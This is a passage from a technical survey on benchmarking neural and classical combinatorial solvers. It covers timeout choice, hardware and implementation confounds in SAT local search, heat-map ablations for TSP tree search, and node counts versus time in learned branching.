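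The unrestricted version redraws all 10,000 variables in the same 20 milliseconds. That is 2 microseconds per variable, within the classical solvers' range of under 12 microseconds per flip, although a redraw is worth less than a flip because it may return the old value. Parallel updates thus spread the time of a network call over the whole formula, and a larger formula spreads it over more updates.

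### Where the cut-off falls

A timeout picks one point on each solver's anytime curve. Tönshoff and colleagues also trained a version that kept the parallel updates but was rewarded for the quality of the current assignment, which penalised every move to a worse one. On the formulas with *k* = 5, this version improved as quickly as ANYCSP at first, then stalled after about 20,000 steps, roughly seven minutes in. The one-variable version improved slowly throughout and had almost caught up with the stalled version when time ran out, with 1,498 false clauses against 1,471. With a seven-minute timeout, the stalled version would have looked far better than the one-variable version, and with a forty-minute timeout the order might well have reversed.

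Their graph colouring test allows an exact reconstruction, because they published the time each solver took on each graph. The task was to colour 100 benchmark graphs with the smallest possible number of colours, which was known in advance. ANYCSP and HybridEA, a strong classical heuristic, each managed 90 within the 20-minute timeout. Counting the graphs each had finished at earlier moments gives this table:

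| Timeout | ANYCSP | HybridEA |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 seconds | 0 | 87 |
| 10 seconds | 84 | 89 |
| 1 minute | 89 | 89 |
| 5 minutes | 90 | 89 |
| 20 minutes | 90 | 90 |

(This takes HybridEA's times to be in milliseconds; in seconds, the longest would exceed the timeout.)

ANYCSP took half a second on even the easiest graphs, probably for start-up work, and HybridEA had coloured most of the collection by then. After five minutes ANYCSP was ahead by a single graph, too small a lead to show which is better. The two look equally good at timeouts of about one minute or longer, but a user with thousands of easy graphs to colour would see a very different ranking.

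### The same minute on another machine

The computer's speed matters because the cut-off matters. On a machine that ran both programs thirty times as fast, a 10-second timeout would be equivalent to a 5-minute timeout on the old one, and the score of 84 to 89 would become 90 to 89 with no change to either solver.

In *A Theoretician's Guide to the Experimental Analysis of Algorithms*, Johnson (2002) makes a well-known objection to timeouts, listing running time as a stopping rule among his "pet peeves". He accepts that someone with limited time may reasonably run a program for an hour and take the best solution. But he argues that a method described this way in a scientific paper "is not a well-defined algorithm", because a different processor or operating system, or a more efficient version of the same program, would give solutions of a different quality. He adds that giving every algorithm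 the same 60 minutes does not solve the problem, because on a machine ten times as fast they would all presumably do better, but their ranking might change substantially.

Small disturbances matter too when a run finishes near the limit. In the colouring test, the exact solver CoSoCo took 1,078 of its 1,200 seconds to colour one graph with 450 vertices. On a computer 12 per cent slower, or one busy with other jobs, the run would have counted as a failure.

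Researchers who cannot rerun an old program sometimes rescale its published times. Accorsi and colleagues describe how vehicle routing researchers do this using public ratings of single-threaded processor speed. If one processor is rated 2,277 and an older one 594, a time measured on the older one is divided by 3.83. They call the result rough, since the processor is only one of several components that affect speed. Johnson prefers to time a standard benchmark program on both machines, ideally one that does similar work to the solvers under study. Early data from a challenge on the travelling salesman problem suggested to him that even these rescaled times would often be wrong by up to a factor of two. Rescaling can therefore support a claim that one solver is fifty times as fast as another, but hardly a claim that it is 1.5 times as fast. It also cannot correct for a timeout that cut a run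 short, because nobody knows what the solver would have found with more time.

### Time spent on the proof

An exact solver that uses branch and bound may find the best solution early and then spend most of its time proving that no better one exists. Comparing its total time with a heuristic's running time therefore includes time spent on a proof that the heuristic does not provide.

*Fast Neural Combinatorial Optimization via Parallel Oracles* (Soleymani, Karalias and colleagues, 2026) tests solvers on maximum coverage, where the goal is to choose a given number of sets that together contain as much weight as possible. Gurobi, a leading commercial integer-programming solver, had 120 seconds per instance. On random instances with 500 sets, it finished in under a second on average when it had to choose 10 sets, but used the full 120 seconds when it had to choose 50. With 50 sets to choose,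 it found the best coverage of any solver, while a simple greedy heuristic reached 99 per cent of that coverage in 0.02 seconds. Because the 120 seconds are only a limit, Gurobi may have found its solution in the first second or the last, and the difference matters to a user who does not need a proof that the solution is optimal.

Accorsi and colleagues suggest an extra column for the time when the exact solver found its last solution. This time slightly favours the solver, because nothing at that point showed that it could stop. An anytime curve avoids the problem, as does the primal integral, which condenses such a curve into one number.

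### Limits tied to the network's own time

Direct solvers produce an answer and stop, often within a fraction of a second, so researchers often limit the other solvers to the network's running time or a small multiple of it. Georgiev, Numeroso and colleagues did this for the travelling salesman problem in *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning for Combinatorial Optimisation* (2023). They trained a GNN first to imitate the steps of two classical graph algorithms and then to predict, for each city, which city comes before it on the best tour. A search that kept the 1,280 most promising partial tours used these predictions to build a complete tour. They gave Gurobi one, three or five times the network's running time and, in a second experiment, a fixed number of seconds. The table gives the average gaps to the optimal tour.

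| | 40 cities | 60 cities | 80 cities | 100 cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 7.5% | 13.3% | 20.1% | 26.9% |
| Gurobi, network's time | 102% | no tour | no tour | no tour |
| Gurobi, 3 times | 15.0% | 35.0% | no tour | no tour |
| Gurobi, 5 times | 6.3% | 21.9% | 25.7% | no tour |
| Gurobi, 3 seconds | 1.0% | 4.1% | 13.1% | 26% |
| Gurobi, 10 seconds | 0.1% | 0.6% | 5.8% | 7% |

Gurobi loses to the network on all but the smallest instances when given up to five times the network's time, but wins in every column when given three seconds, though only barely at 100 cities. These results are consistent because the network took about 0.09 seconds for 40 cities and 0.23 seconds for 100, so three seconds is between 13 and 34 times as long. The relative limits measure what Gurobi can do in under 1.2 seconds, some of which it spends setting up the problem before the search begins.

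A relative limit has the advantage of growing with the instance, whereas a fixed number of seconds is generous for small instances and tight for large ones. The weakness of a relative limit is that a competing solver's score depends on how fast the network runs. If Georgiev and colleagues doubled the speed of their network, Gurobi's results would get worse, and a paper with a slower network would report better results for Gurobi. Results under relative limits can therefore be compared across papers only if the papers also report the limits in seconds.

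The choice of baseline matters more than the multiple. A general integer-programming solver is a weak baseline for routing problems, and Accorsi and colleagues advise against relying on one. In the experiments of Georgiev and colleagues, Christofides' algorithm, a classical construction method from 1976, took 0.10 seconds on 100 cities and left a gap of 12.1 per cent, less than half the network's gap in less than half its time. On 1,000 cities, a greedy heuristic took 0.05 seconds and left a gap of 28.8 per cent, while the network took 67 seconds and left a gap of 40.5 per cent. Concorde, an exact solver built for this one problem, always found the optimal tour even under the strictest limit, although it did not always have time to prove that the tour was optimal. Georgiev and colleagues report all of this openly, but someone who saw only the comparison with Gurobi would get the wrong impression.

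### Several limits in one table

Many published tables give each method a different limit, often the one its inventors used. The maximum-cut experiment of Soleymani and colleagues is a recent example. Their network produces 1,000 candidate cuts at once and returns the largest. They tested it on 35 Gset graphs and measured gaps to the published results of breakout local search (BLS), a classical heuristic for maximum cut.

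| Method | Limit | Mean gap | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| New network | 1,000 candidates | 0.87% | 0.21 s |
| BLS | 1 second | 0.22% | 1 s |
| Gurobi | 1 second | 1.28% | 0.99 s |
| ANYCSP | 180 seconds | 0.95% | 171 s |
| RUN-CSP | 1,600 steps | 3.03% | 7.2 s |
| ECO-DQN | 2 steps per vertex | 11.89% | 62 s |

Soleymani and colleagues conclude that their network beats ANYCSP on quality and is more than 800 times as fast. That ratio comes mostly from the choice of a 180-second timeout. ANYCSP keeps the best cut it has found and can stop at any moment, but the experiment does not show how good its cut was after one second or ten. Soleymani and colleagues note that their results show quality at the chosen budgets, not the time each method needs to reach the same quality. They also gave ECO-DQN half as many steps per vertex as Nath and Kuhnle did.

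The same solver with the same timeout gave different results in two studies. Tönshoff and colleagues had run their solver, ANYCSP, on the same 35 graphs as Soleymani and colleagues, with the same 180-second timeout and the same number of parallel runs. Their results for the individual graphs work out to a mean gap below 0.25 per cent, a quarter of what Soleymani and colleagues measured for ANYCSP and well under the new network's 0.87 per cent. (This upper limit can be calculated because a best cut always contains at least half the edges.) The graphics processors differed, but the more likely cause is that Soleymani and colleagues took a ready-trained copy of ANYCSP from a benchmark package. By Tönshoff and colleagues' figures, the new network is much faster than ANYCSP but finds clearly worse cuts.

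The time column also needs care. The table above gives the new network's time as 0.21 seconds per graph, but a second table in the same paper gives 0.055 seconds, just over a quarter of that, for the same 1,000 candidates and the same average cut. The shorter time leaves out loading the graph and computing some of the network's input features, which may account for the difference.

To their credit, Soleymani and colleagues included a one-second run of BLS, a heuristic published in 2013, and its gap was a quarter of their network's. Extra time would not help the network much. Going from 200 candidates to 5,000 raised its average cut from 8,907 to 8,910, while BLS reached 8,967. The heuristic's advantage is larger on quadratic assignment, the problem of placing facilities at locations so that goods travel as little as possible. There the network had a mean gap of 26.4 per cent after 0.036 seconds,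 while a tabu search from 1991 had a gap of 0.04 per cent after one second. The table has no result for the tabu search at 0.036 seconds, so it cannot show whether there is any time limit at which a user should prefer the network.

### Units between steps and seconds

A step count is reproducible but ignores how much work a step takes, and a time in seconds has the opposite fault. Several solvers use units that lie in between. The idea is to count a few kinds of operation that account for most of the running time and give each kind a fixed weight:

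$$W = w_1 n_1 + w_2 n_2 + \dots$$

Here *n*₁ is the number of operations of the first kind, *w*₁ is the weight given to that kind, and so on. If the weights are right, running time is roughly *W* times a constant that depends on the machine. A run that stops at a fixed *W* gives the same answer on a busy computer as on an idle one.

CPLEX, IBM's integer-programming solver, measures such "deterministic time" in ticks, based roughly on the number of memory accesses its code makes. One purpose is to keep parallel runs repeatable. Threads that exchange results after a fixed number of ticks always do so at the same point in the search. If they exchanged results at fixed clock times, the results would differ between runs and the search would take different paths. IBM's documentation says that the number of ticks per second stays roughly constant on one platform under the same load, except in very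 short runs. The rate differs between platforms.

Gurobi has a similar quantity, the work unit, and lets users set a limit in work units instead of seconds. One unit corresponds very roughly to one second on a single thread, but the ratio varies with the hardware and the problem. Gurobi guarantees identical counts only for the same problem on the same hardware with the same settings. Work units and CPLEX ticks can't be used to compare the two solvers, because they are different quantities with private definitions.

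The SAT solvers CaDiCaL and Kissat measure effort in ticks, which are publicly defined. Both solvers spend most of their time on propagation, and most of that time goes to fetching data from memory. Processors fetch memory in blocks called cache lines, typically of 64 bytes. Ticks estimate how many cache lines propagation touches, counting the lines that hold the list of clauses to check for a variable, plus one for each clause the solver has to open. Kissat uses ticks to divide its effort between two modes of search and to keep simplification of the formula to a set share of the total. The estimate treats all cache lines alike, although a line already in the processor's fastest cache arrives about a hundred times sooner than one from main memory. A tick therefore takes longer on large formulas, which do not fit in the cache.

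The automated theorem prover Vampire can stop a run after a set number of machine instructions, which the processor counts. The count hardly changes when other programs are running, but it depends on the type of processor and on the compiler, which may translate the same source code into more or fewer instructions. An instruction that waits for main memory also counts the same as one that does not. For learned solvers, a worse problem is that the count understates the computation a neural network does on an ordinary processor, because a single vector instruction can do sixteen multiplications and counts as one. If the network runs on a graphics processor, the count leaves out its work entirely.

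Work on ENIGMA limits runs by "abstract time" instead of seconds. ENIGMA guides the theorem prover E, which repeatedly takes one clause from a waiting list and derives everything that follows from it together with the clauses it has already taken. A model trained on earlier proofs scores the waiting clauses. Under abstract time, each run stops after the prover has generated a fixed number of clauses. This is useful for finding out whether the model chooses well before anyone has made it fast. But abstract time is in effect a step limit, so it doesn't count the time the model takes to score clauses.

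None of these units suits a comparison between a GNN on a graphics processor and a local search on a CPU, because none of them measures both kinds of work. Researchers can still record a count and a time for each solver separately. Johnson recommends stopping each program at a fixed count of something easy to measure, such as neighbourhoods searched or branching steps, and reporting both running time and solution quality for a range of counts. Researchers can then build a table for any time limit and print each solver's count next to its result. For the MAX-5-SAT test, ANYCSP's entry would list 20 minutes, about 60,000 steps and 1,103 false clauses. A laboratory with a faster graphics processor could run the same number of steps, check the 1,103 figure, and see how much of the 20 minutes was due to the slower hardware.

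## How much of a speed difference is the code and not the algorithm?

Two implementations of the same algorithm rarely run equally fast. They should take the same number of steps, but their time per step will differ, because it depends on both how much computation the algorithm needs per step and how fast the code performs it. Code speed is an implementation confound, because it changes the result of a comparison without being part of either algorithm. This confound commonly comes from the programming language, the data structures a program maintains between steps, the fixed time spent starting up and reading files, and the choice of which stages to time.

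### Python and C++

An interpreter runs Python programs. It reads one instruction at a time, looks up the type of every value and calls a suitable routine. A C++ compiler does this work before the program starts, so adding two numbers becomes a single machine instruction. In loops made of small operations, C++ is often tens of times as fast as Python.

Local search consists almost entirely of loops over small operations, which run much more slowly in Python than in a compiled language. A neural network slows down much less, because the Python code only issues a few large matrix operations and a compiled library does the arithmetic. Writing both solvers in Python therefore does not make a comparison fair. In an invented example, the learned solver L needs 20 seconds and the classical solver C needs 1 second. If a programmer writes both in Python and each of C's steps now takes 50 times as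 long, C needs 50 seconds and L still needs little more than 20, so L is now the faster solver although neither algorithm has changed.

Schidler and Szeider (2025), in *Extracting Problem Structure with LLMs for Optimized SAT Local Search*, had to allow for slow code when they judged local searches written by language models. They gave each model a Python program that translates a problem, such as graph colouring, into SAT, and asked for a local search suited to that translation. The exact solver CaDiCaL then used the assignment the search found as its first guess for each variable. They explain that they allowed each search 60 seconds because Python is slow and a shorter timeout would have made the candidates harder to tell apart.

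A minute of local search is long here, because the candidates were ranked on instances that CaDiCaL could solve alone in 10 to 60 seconds. The score counted CaDiCaL's time after the local search but not the minute spent on the search itself. This is a reasonable way to choose among candidates that are all in Python, but it cannot show that any of them saves time overall. It may also favour the wrong candidates, because a search that does most of its work in a compiled library loses little time to the Python interpreter, while one with a better rule and a plain Python loop loses a lot.

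### WalkSAT's break counts

Two C++ programs can also differ in speed, and WalkSAT is an example. WalkSAT usually flips either a random variable in the chosen clause or the one with the lowest break count, which is the number of clauses that the flip would newly violate. In the most common version, if a variable in the clause has a break count of zero, the program skips this choice and flips that variable.

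A literal is a variable or its negation. A variable's break count is the number of clauses in which it supplies the only true literal. In the formula (x1 or not x2) and (x2 or not x3), with x1 false and the other two variables true, x2 supplies the only true literal in the second clause. The break count is therefore 1 for x2 and 0 for x1 and x3.

One way to implement this is caching: the program stores a break count for every variable and corrects the stored counts after each flip. It also stores the number of true literals in each clause. A flip changes that number by one in every clause that contains the variable, and four of the possible changes matter:

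| True literals in the clause | Correction to the break counts |
|---|---|
| from 0 to 1 | add 1 for the flipped variable |
| from 1 to 2 | subtract 1 for the variable that had satisfied the clause alone |
| from 2 to 1 | add 1 for the variable that now satisfies the clause alone |
| from 1 to 0 | subtract 1 for the flipped variable |

The change from 2 to 1 true literals is the slow one, because the program has to read through the clause to find the literal that is still true. Balint, Biere and colleagues (2014), in *Improving implementation of SLS solvers for SAT and new heuristics for k-SAT*, avoided this with a trick from exact SAT solvers. For each clause, their program stores the XOR of the numbers of all variables that currently make it true. XOR compares two numbers in binary and writes a 1 wherever their digits differ, so applying the same number twice cancels it out. If variables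 5 and 9 both make a clause true, the program stores 5 XOR 9, which is 12. When variable 5 flips, 12 XOR 5 gives 9, the remaining variable. This replaces a pass through the clause with one operation and doesn't change any of the search's decisions.

Balint and colleagues added the trick to two local search solvers, probSAT and Sparrow, and timed the old and new versions with a limit of 900 seconds. They tested them on random formulas with three to seven variables per clause and on a set of hard combinatorial formulas. They concluded that the new code speeds up local search solvers of all types.

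Instead of caching break counts, a program can recompute them when needed. After each flip, it updates only the number of true literals in each clause and the list of false clauses. To choose the next flip, it visits the clauses that each of the three variables in the chosen false clause currently makes true, and counts those with only one true literal. Liu (2015), in *An Efficient Implementation for WalkSAT*, calculates that in random 3-SAT with 4.2 clauses per variable, a variable makes about 6.3 clauses true, so the program visits at most about 18.9 clauses per step.

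Balint and Schöning (2016), in *Engineering a Lightweight and Efficient Local Search SAT Solver*, found that recomputation was faster than caching, even though it adds up to 18.9 clause visits per flip to the roughly 12.6 that both versions need. They wrote probSAT and WalkSAT in both styles within one program and ran them on 100 random 3-SAT formulas with a million variables each. All versions started from the same random seed, so the two styles of each solver made the same flips in the same order.

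| | Caching | Recomputing |
|---|---|---|
| Flips per second | about 140,000 | about 220,000 |
| Solved by probSAT in 15,000 seconds | 72 | 100 |
| Solved by WalkSAT in 15,000 seconds | 65 | 100 |

The likely reason is that caching computes many values the search never uses. Each flip changes the break counts of variables scattered across the formula, but the next step looks at only three variables. Most of the stored counts change again before the program reads them. In a formula with a million variables, many of these updates also wait for main memory.

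A 1.6-fold difference in speed became a difference of 28 or 35 solved formulas because the caching version ran out of time at about the point where a typical run succeeds. In 15,000 seconds, it makes about 2.1 billion flips, or 2,100 per variable, while the recomputing version makes about 3,300 per variable. On formulas with 100,000 to 500,000 variables, Balint and Schöning found that probSAT needed about 2,000 flips per variable whatever the size, and that WalkSAT also needed a roughly constant number per variable. With twice the time, both versions might well have solved every formula.

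The speed advantage of recomputing the counts shrinks as clauses get longer, and from 5-SAT upwards recomputing is the slower method. This is because each step has to visit more clauses, up to 250 for 5-SAT at 20 clauses per variable by Liu's formula. A researcher who times a fast 3-SAT program on 5-SAT may therefore be testing a slow version of the baseline.

### Rewriting the same solver

Liu's own program, WalkSNC, recomputes break counts but avoids finishing most of them. It checks the variables of the false clause in random order and abandons a variable as soon as it finds a clause that flipping it would break. If it finds none, it flips that variable immediately. If flipping each of the three variables would break a clause, it finishes the counts only when WalkSAT's rule calls for the variable with the lowest count.

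Liu compared WalkSNC with the latest version of the standard WalkSAT program, giving each run 5,000 seconds. On random formulas with a million variables, WalkSNC succeeded in 99.8 per cent of runs and the standard program in 89.2 per cent. Liu also reports average times that count each failed run as 50,000 seconds. These were 499 seconds for WalkSNC and 6,159 for the standard program, a twelvefold difference. But penalties for failed runs make up about 5,400 of the 6,159 seconds. Successful runs averaged about 400 seconds for WalkSNC and 850 for the standard program, a twofold difference. Liu does not give the standard program's settings, so some of that twofold difference may come from a different probability of random moves and not from faster code.

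The choice of baseline code matters for the same reason, but few papers on new solvers take the trouble to use a faster version of the baseline. Balint and Schöning did so in *Choosing Probability Distributions for Stochastic Local Search*, which introduced probSAT. They compared probSAT with their own version of WalkSAT because it ran about 1.35 times as fast as the original author's program. Timing the original program would have widened probSAT's lead by about a third without any change to probSAT.

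Code changes are not always easy to separate from algorithm changes. For the 2013 SAT Competition, Balint and Schöning rewrote probSAT's loops to stop at a marker value in the data instead of using a counter, which made the program about 15 per cent faster on formulas with 10,000 variables. They also stopped picking the next false clause at random from the list and instead used the number of flips made so far to cycle through it. This improved performance by around another 70 per cent. They suspect that cycling makes the search less likely to undo a change on the next step. Published pseudocode with only the instruction "pick a false clause" covers both versions, although they make different moves. A step count would reflect this difference but not the effect of the faster loops.

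How a solver is coded can also determine which algorithms are fast enough to use. A more detailed break count records how many clauses a flip would reduce from two true literals to one, from three to two, and so on. Programs that recompute their counts get these numbers with little extra work, because they visit the relevant clauses anyway. Balint and colleagues added them to probSAT's selection rule. On the 5-SAT formulas of a 2012 competition, the number solved rose from 67 to 107, and the average time fell from 578 to 207 seconds. This improvement is algorithmic, but someone who tried the same idea in code that caches the counts might have found it too slow to be worth publishing.

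Outside SAT, Kriegel, Schubert and Zimek (2017), in *The (black) art of runtime evaluation*, timed different implementations of the same data-mining algorithms, mainly for clustering, and found that they could differ in speed by orders of magnitude. The gaps between the SAT programs are smaller because specialists who cared about speed wrote all of them. Even so, SAT programs that follow the same or nearly the same rule differ in speed by factors of 1.35 to 2. If a paper reports that a new solver is 1.5 times as fast as a rival's separately written program, the code alone could explain the difference.

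### Start-up and files

Start-up time barely matters in an hour-long run but can take up most of a short one. Sparrow's times in the G4SATBench tests suggest that it spent about 7 of its 13 milliseconds on start-up. If so, halving the start-up time would have cut its measured time by about a quarter without changing the search.

Passing files between the programs in a pipeline also takes time. Many learned routing solvers use a Python program to produce a heat map, a table that scores each edge by how likely it is to belong to the best tour. A C++ search then reads that table from disk. A heat map for 1,000 cities has a million entries, and one for 10,000 cities has a hundred million. The time to write and read it depends on the file format and the disk, not on the quality of the scores. Including or omitting this time can change the outcome of a comparison, as a dispute over such heat maps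 shows.

### Replacing only the network

Rewriting one solver to match the speed of another is laborious, and nobody can be sure when the code is good enough. There is a stronger control for solvers that combine a network with a conventional search. The researcher leaves the search code untouched, replaces the network's output with something trivial and runs the search for the same time. If the results barely change, the search and not the network was responsible for them. The speed of the search code cancels out because both versions use the same program. (Nath and Kuhnle's SoftTabu followed a similar idea under a step limit.)

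Xia, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, applied this control to the travelling salesman problem and examined four learned methods that differ mainly in how they train the network. ATT-GCN learns from solved small instances and merges heat maps of small regions into a large one. DIFUSCO, a diffusion model, learns from solved instances of the same size as the test instances. It starts from noise and refines its prediction in many passes. DIMES uses reinforcement learning, and UTSP trains without solutions, using a formula that rewards short tours.

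All four hand their heat maps to a Monte Carlo tree search. Despite the name, this is mainly a local search that improves one tour at a time. It builds a random tour and improves it with 2-opt moves. Then it repeatedly removes *k* edges and adds *k* others, choosing the new edges at random in proportion to a score called the edge potential:

$$Z_{ij} = \frac{W_{ij}}{\Omega_i} + \alpha\sqrt{\frac{\ln(M+1)}{Q_{ij}+1}}$$

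*W*ᵢⱼ is the current weight of the edge between cities *i* and *j*, which starts at 100 times its heat-map score, and Ωᵢ is the average weight of city *i*'s edges. *Q*ᵢⱼ is the number of times the search has chosen this edge, and *M* is the total number of choices so far. The first term favours edges with high weights, the second favours edges that the search has rarely tried, and the constant α sets the balance between them. Whenever a move shortens the tour, the search raises the weights of the edges that the move added.

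In place of the network, Xia and colleagues put a formula that they call SoftDist, which uses only the distances *d* between cities:

$$\Phi_{ij} = \frac{e^{-d_{ij}/\tau}}{\sum_{k \ne i} e^{-d_{ik}/\tau}}$$

Shorter edges get higher scores, and a single parameter, τ, controls how steeply the scores fall with distance. Xia and colleagues chose τ by running the full tree search on generated instances with a range of values. The best value for 500 cities in a square of side 1 was 0.0066. With that value, an edge of length 0.04 scores about a twentieth as much as an edge of length 0.02 from the same city.

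The search ran on the same type of processor for every heat map, with the time limits from earlier papers. The limits were 1.67 minutes for the whole set of 500-city instances, 3.34 minutes for the 1,000-city set and about 16.8 minutes for the 10,000-city set. The gaps are averages relative to the optimal tours or, for 10,000 cities, to the best tours that the classical solver LKH-3 found in 8.8 hours. The last column gives the time taken to produce the heat maps for the 1,000-city set.

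| Source of heat map | 500 cities | 1,000 cities | 10,000 cities | Heat-map time, 1,000 cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIFUSCO | 0.51% | 1.18% | 2.77% | 11.86 min |
| SoftDist | 1.44% | 2.20% | 3.13% | under 0.01 s |
| ATT-GCN | 1.64% | 2.37% | 3.80% | 0.73 min |
| DIMES | 1.77% | 2.44% | 3.23% | 2.08 min |
| UTSP | 3.41% | 4.40% | – | 3.35 min |

SoftDist beat three of the four networks at every size for which there are results. The fourth, DIFUSCO, produced better tours than SoftDist, so its network contributes something that distances alone do not, but generating its heat maps for 1,000 cities took about 3.6 times as long as the search. Xia and colleagues regenerated DIFUSCO's heat maps themselves and warn that problems in its code may have inflated its gaps.

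On 10,000 cities, SoftDist gave the best results of all the heat maps for searches of up to about 230 seconds, but not at longer limits. A better heat map may therefore improve results only if the search has time to use it.

A second test used UTSP's published search settings, which vary with the number of cities and add randomness to the search. The time limits were less than half as long, about 0.68 minutes for 500 cities and 1.44 minutes for 1,000. Xia and colleagues also added an empty heat map, in which every edge has the same tiny score.

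| Source of heat map | 500 cities | 1,000 cities |
|---|---|---|
| DIFUSCO | 0.90% | 1.56% |
| ATT-GCN | 1.02% | 1.58% |
| SoftDist | 1.03% | 1.73% |
| Empty | 1.06% | 1.85% |
| UTSP | 1.09% | 1.65% |
| DIMES | 1.26% | 2.11% |

An empty heat map, which scores all edges equally, gave shorter tours than DIMES's network at both sizes and than UTSP's at 500 cities. It can do this well because, although all edges start with the same potential, the search then raises the weights of edges that appear in successful moves.

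At 1,000 cities, the new settings cut UTSP's gap from 4.40 to 1.65 per cent in less than half the search time. Under those settings, replacing its heat map with an empty one raised the gap by 0.20 percentage points. The settings therefore reduced the gap by more than ten times as much as the network did. A paper that introduced a new heat map together with new search settings could easily credit the heat map with an improvement that came mostly from the settings.

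This control doesn't test whether the search itself is any good, so Xia and colleagues also compared it with LKH-3. Both programs are in C++ and ran on the same processor, with the same number of threads and the same search time. The published figures are ratios of gaps, which imply that LKH-3's gaps under the first set of time limits were about 0.01, 0.09 and 0.94 per cent for the three sizes. The tree search had gaps of 0.51, 1.18 and 2.77 per cent, even with DIFUSCO's heat maps. The comparison favoured DIFUSCO, since LKH-3 got no extra time for the minutes DIFUSCO spent producing its heat maps.

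### The dispute over UTSP's clock

UTSP's first author, Yimeng Min, replied in *Comment on paper* (Min, 2024), which divides the pipeline into three stages: generating the heat maps, saving and loading them, and searching. According to Min, UTSP's published time covered all three stages, while SoftDist's covered only the first and last. Xia and colleagues had also rerun every search on one processor but had not rerun heat map generation on one graphics processor, so the times for that stage came from different hardware.

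A large part of the difference can come from the code. For 1,000 cities under UTSP's settings, Xia and colleagues list 3.35 minutes for UTSP's heat maps and 1.45 for its search, against 1.44 minutes in total for SoftDist. UTSP seems to take more than three times as long. But Min puts the generation of UTSP's heat maps at one second without file operations. If that is right, nearly all of the 3.35 minutes went into reading and writing files, and the two methods take practically the same time. UTSP also has the better result, with a gap of 1.65 per cent against 1.73 for SoftDist.

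Min is right that the two times were not comparable, and the correction removes the argument that UTSP is slower than SoftDist. The times reported for other learned methods may have the same problem. DIFUSCO had the smallest gaps in both experiments, so the main reason to prefer SoftDist is that DIFUSCO takes so long to produce its heat maps. If file operations accounted for most of that time too, DIFUSCO would be better than SoftDist on both speed and gap. This is unlikely, because a diffusion model has to run its network many times for each instance, but settling it would require timing the stages separately.

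The comment changes much less about the quality of the tours. The search had almost the same time with every heat map, so the gaps do not depend on how anyone timed the earlier stages. Min argues only from the result for 1,000 cities under UTSP's own settings. At 500 cities under the same settings, SoftDist has a smaller gap than UTSP, 1.03 per cent against 1.09, and the empty heat map also beats UTSP. These differences are a few hundredths of a percentage point, the search makes random choices, and neither side reports how much the results vary between runs, so they do not show that either method is better. Min concludes that learned heat maps are superior, but a lead of 0.08 points at one size cannot support that. The original claim that a simple formula outperforms the networks is also too strong for UTSP under its own settings. The results do show that the network makes very little difference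 and that LKH-3 does much better than the search with any of these heat maps.

Min also objects that Xia and colleagues tuned SoftDist's parameter but not the other methods. That is true, and it affects the first experiment most, where UTSP ran with settings its designers had not chosen. Under its own settings, UTSP went from far behind SoftDist to level with it. Replacing the network inside fixed code is therefore a fair test only if the code's settings suit both versions.

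Later work supports this. *Rethinking the "Heatmap + Monte Carlo Tree Search" Paradigm for Solving Large Scale TSP* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that the settings of the tree search strongly affect the quality of the tours. It also found that a heat map built from each city's nearest neighbours, without any training, could match or beat the learned ones.

### Random values in a tree search

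The same control was also decisive for maximum independent set, the problem of finding the largest set of vertices in a graph with no edge between any two. A well-known learned solver from 2018 uses a GNN to score the vertices and a tree search to build solutions from the scores. In *What's Wrong with Deep Learning in Tree Search for Combinatorial Optimization*, Böther, Kißig and colleagues (2022) rewrote this solver and replaced the network's scores with random numbers. The results were about as good. They traced the solver's strength to classical parts of the code, especially kernelization, which shrinks the graph by removing vertices whose place in some best solution is already clear. The original experiments had compared the network and these classical parts together against other solvers, so the network was credited with gains that came from the classical parts.

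Replacing a network's output with random numbers is a stricter test than replacing it with SoftDist's formula, because random numbers carry no information about the instance. A network that cannot beat them has added nothing that the search uses. But Böther and colleagues also analysed a newer solver for independent sets that relies on reinforcement learning, and found that its GNN was responsible for the good solutions.

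## When a network guides an exact solver, should one count nodes or seconds?

An exact solver splits a problem into subproblems, which are the nodes of a search tree. Researchers who train a network to choose the splits hope for a smaller tree, and they usually report the number of nodes as well as the seconds, because a node count doesn't depend on the speed of the machine. But the node count leaves out the time the network takes and the large amount of work that some classical rules do.

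### Branching decisions

In branch and bound, the branching decision is which fractional variable to split on. Any choice eventually leads to a correct answer, but a poor one produces two subproblems nearly as hard as the parent problem, so the tree grows. MiniSat and CaDiCaL use conflict-driven search, where the decision is which variable to set next and to what value. A good decision forces the values of many other variables, so the solver soon reaches a solution or a contradiction it can learn from.

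Strong branching, the most thorough classical rule for integer programs, tries out every candidate variable before choosing one to split on. Suppose the linear program at a node has a minimum cost of 100. Splitting on x would give subproblems with costs of 104 and 103, and splitting on y would give 101 and 110. Strong branching multiplies the two increases, which gives 4 × 3 = 12 for x and 1 × 10 = 10 for y, so it splits on x. Large increases help because they bring a subproblem closer to the cost at which the solver discards it.

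Strong branching solves 2*K* linear programs to test *K* fractional variables for one branching decision. Dey, Dubey and colleagues (2021) note in *A Theoretical and Computational Analysis of Full Strong-Branching* that it produces much smaller trees in experiments than any other known rule, but it is too slow to use at every node. The default rule of SCIP, an open-source integer-programming solver, therefore uses strong branching mainly early in the search. Later, it uses earlier splits on a variable to estimate how much splitting on it again would raise the linear-programming bound.

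MiniSat's rule, VSIDS, takes far less computation. It keeps a counter for each variable, raises it whenever the variable takes part in a contradiction, and picks the variable with the highest counter. The counters usually start at zero, so the first decisions are poorly informed.

### What ten network calls can save

Kurin and colleagues aimed their network, Graph-Q-SAT, at this warm-up period. In training, the network lost a tenth of a point for every decision that did not finish the formula, so it learned to keep the search short, whatever the time per decision. They then compared the time of MiniSat alone with the time of MiniSat guided by the network:

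$$W_{\text{alone}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} P(t) \qquad\qquad W_{\text{guided}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T/S} P(t) + \sum_{t=1}^{K} I(t)$$

Here *P*(*t*) is the time propagation takes after decision *t*, and *I*(*t*) is the time one network call takes. As before, *T* is the number of decisions MiniSat needs alone, *S* is the factor by which guidance reduces that number, and *K* is the number of network calls. Guidance saves time overall if the calls together take less time than the propagation they avoid. If the network runs at every decision, then *K* = *T*/*S*, and if *P* and *I* are constant, the condition becomes *I* < (*S* − 1)*P*. A network that halves the number of decisions must therefore run faster than a single round of propagation.

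Kurin and colleagues trained on satisfiable random 3-SAT formulas with 50 variables. The table gives the median number of decisions MiniSat needed alone (without restarts) and the range, over five training runs, of the factor *S* by which the network reduced decisions.

| Formulas | Decisions, MiniSat alone | Reduction factor *S* |
|---|---|---|
| 50 variables, satisfiable | 38 | 2.3–2.7 |
| 100 variables, satisfiable | 232 | 3.5–4.4 |
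| 250 variables, satisfiable | 62,192 | 2.9–5.2 |
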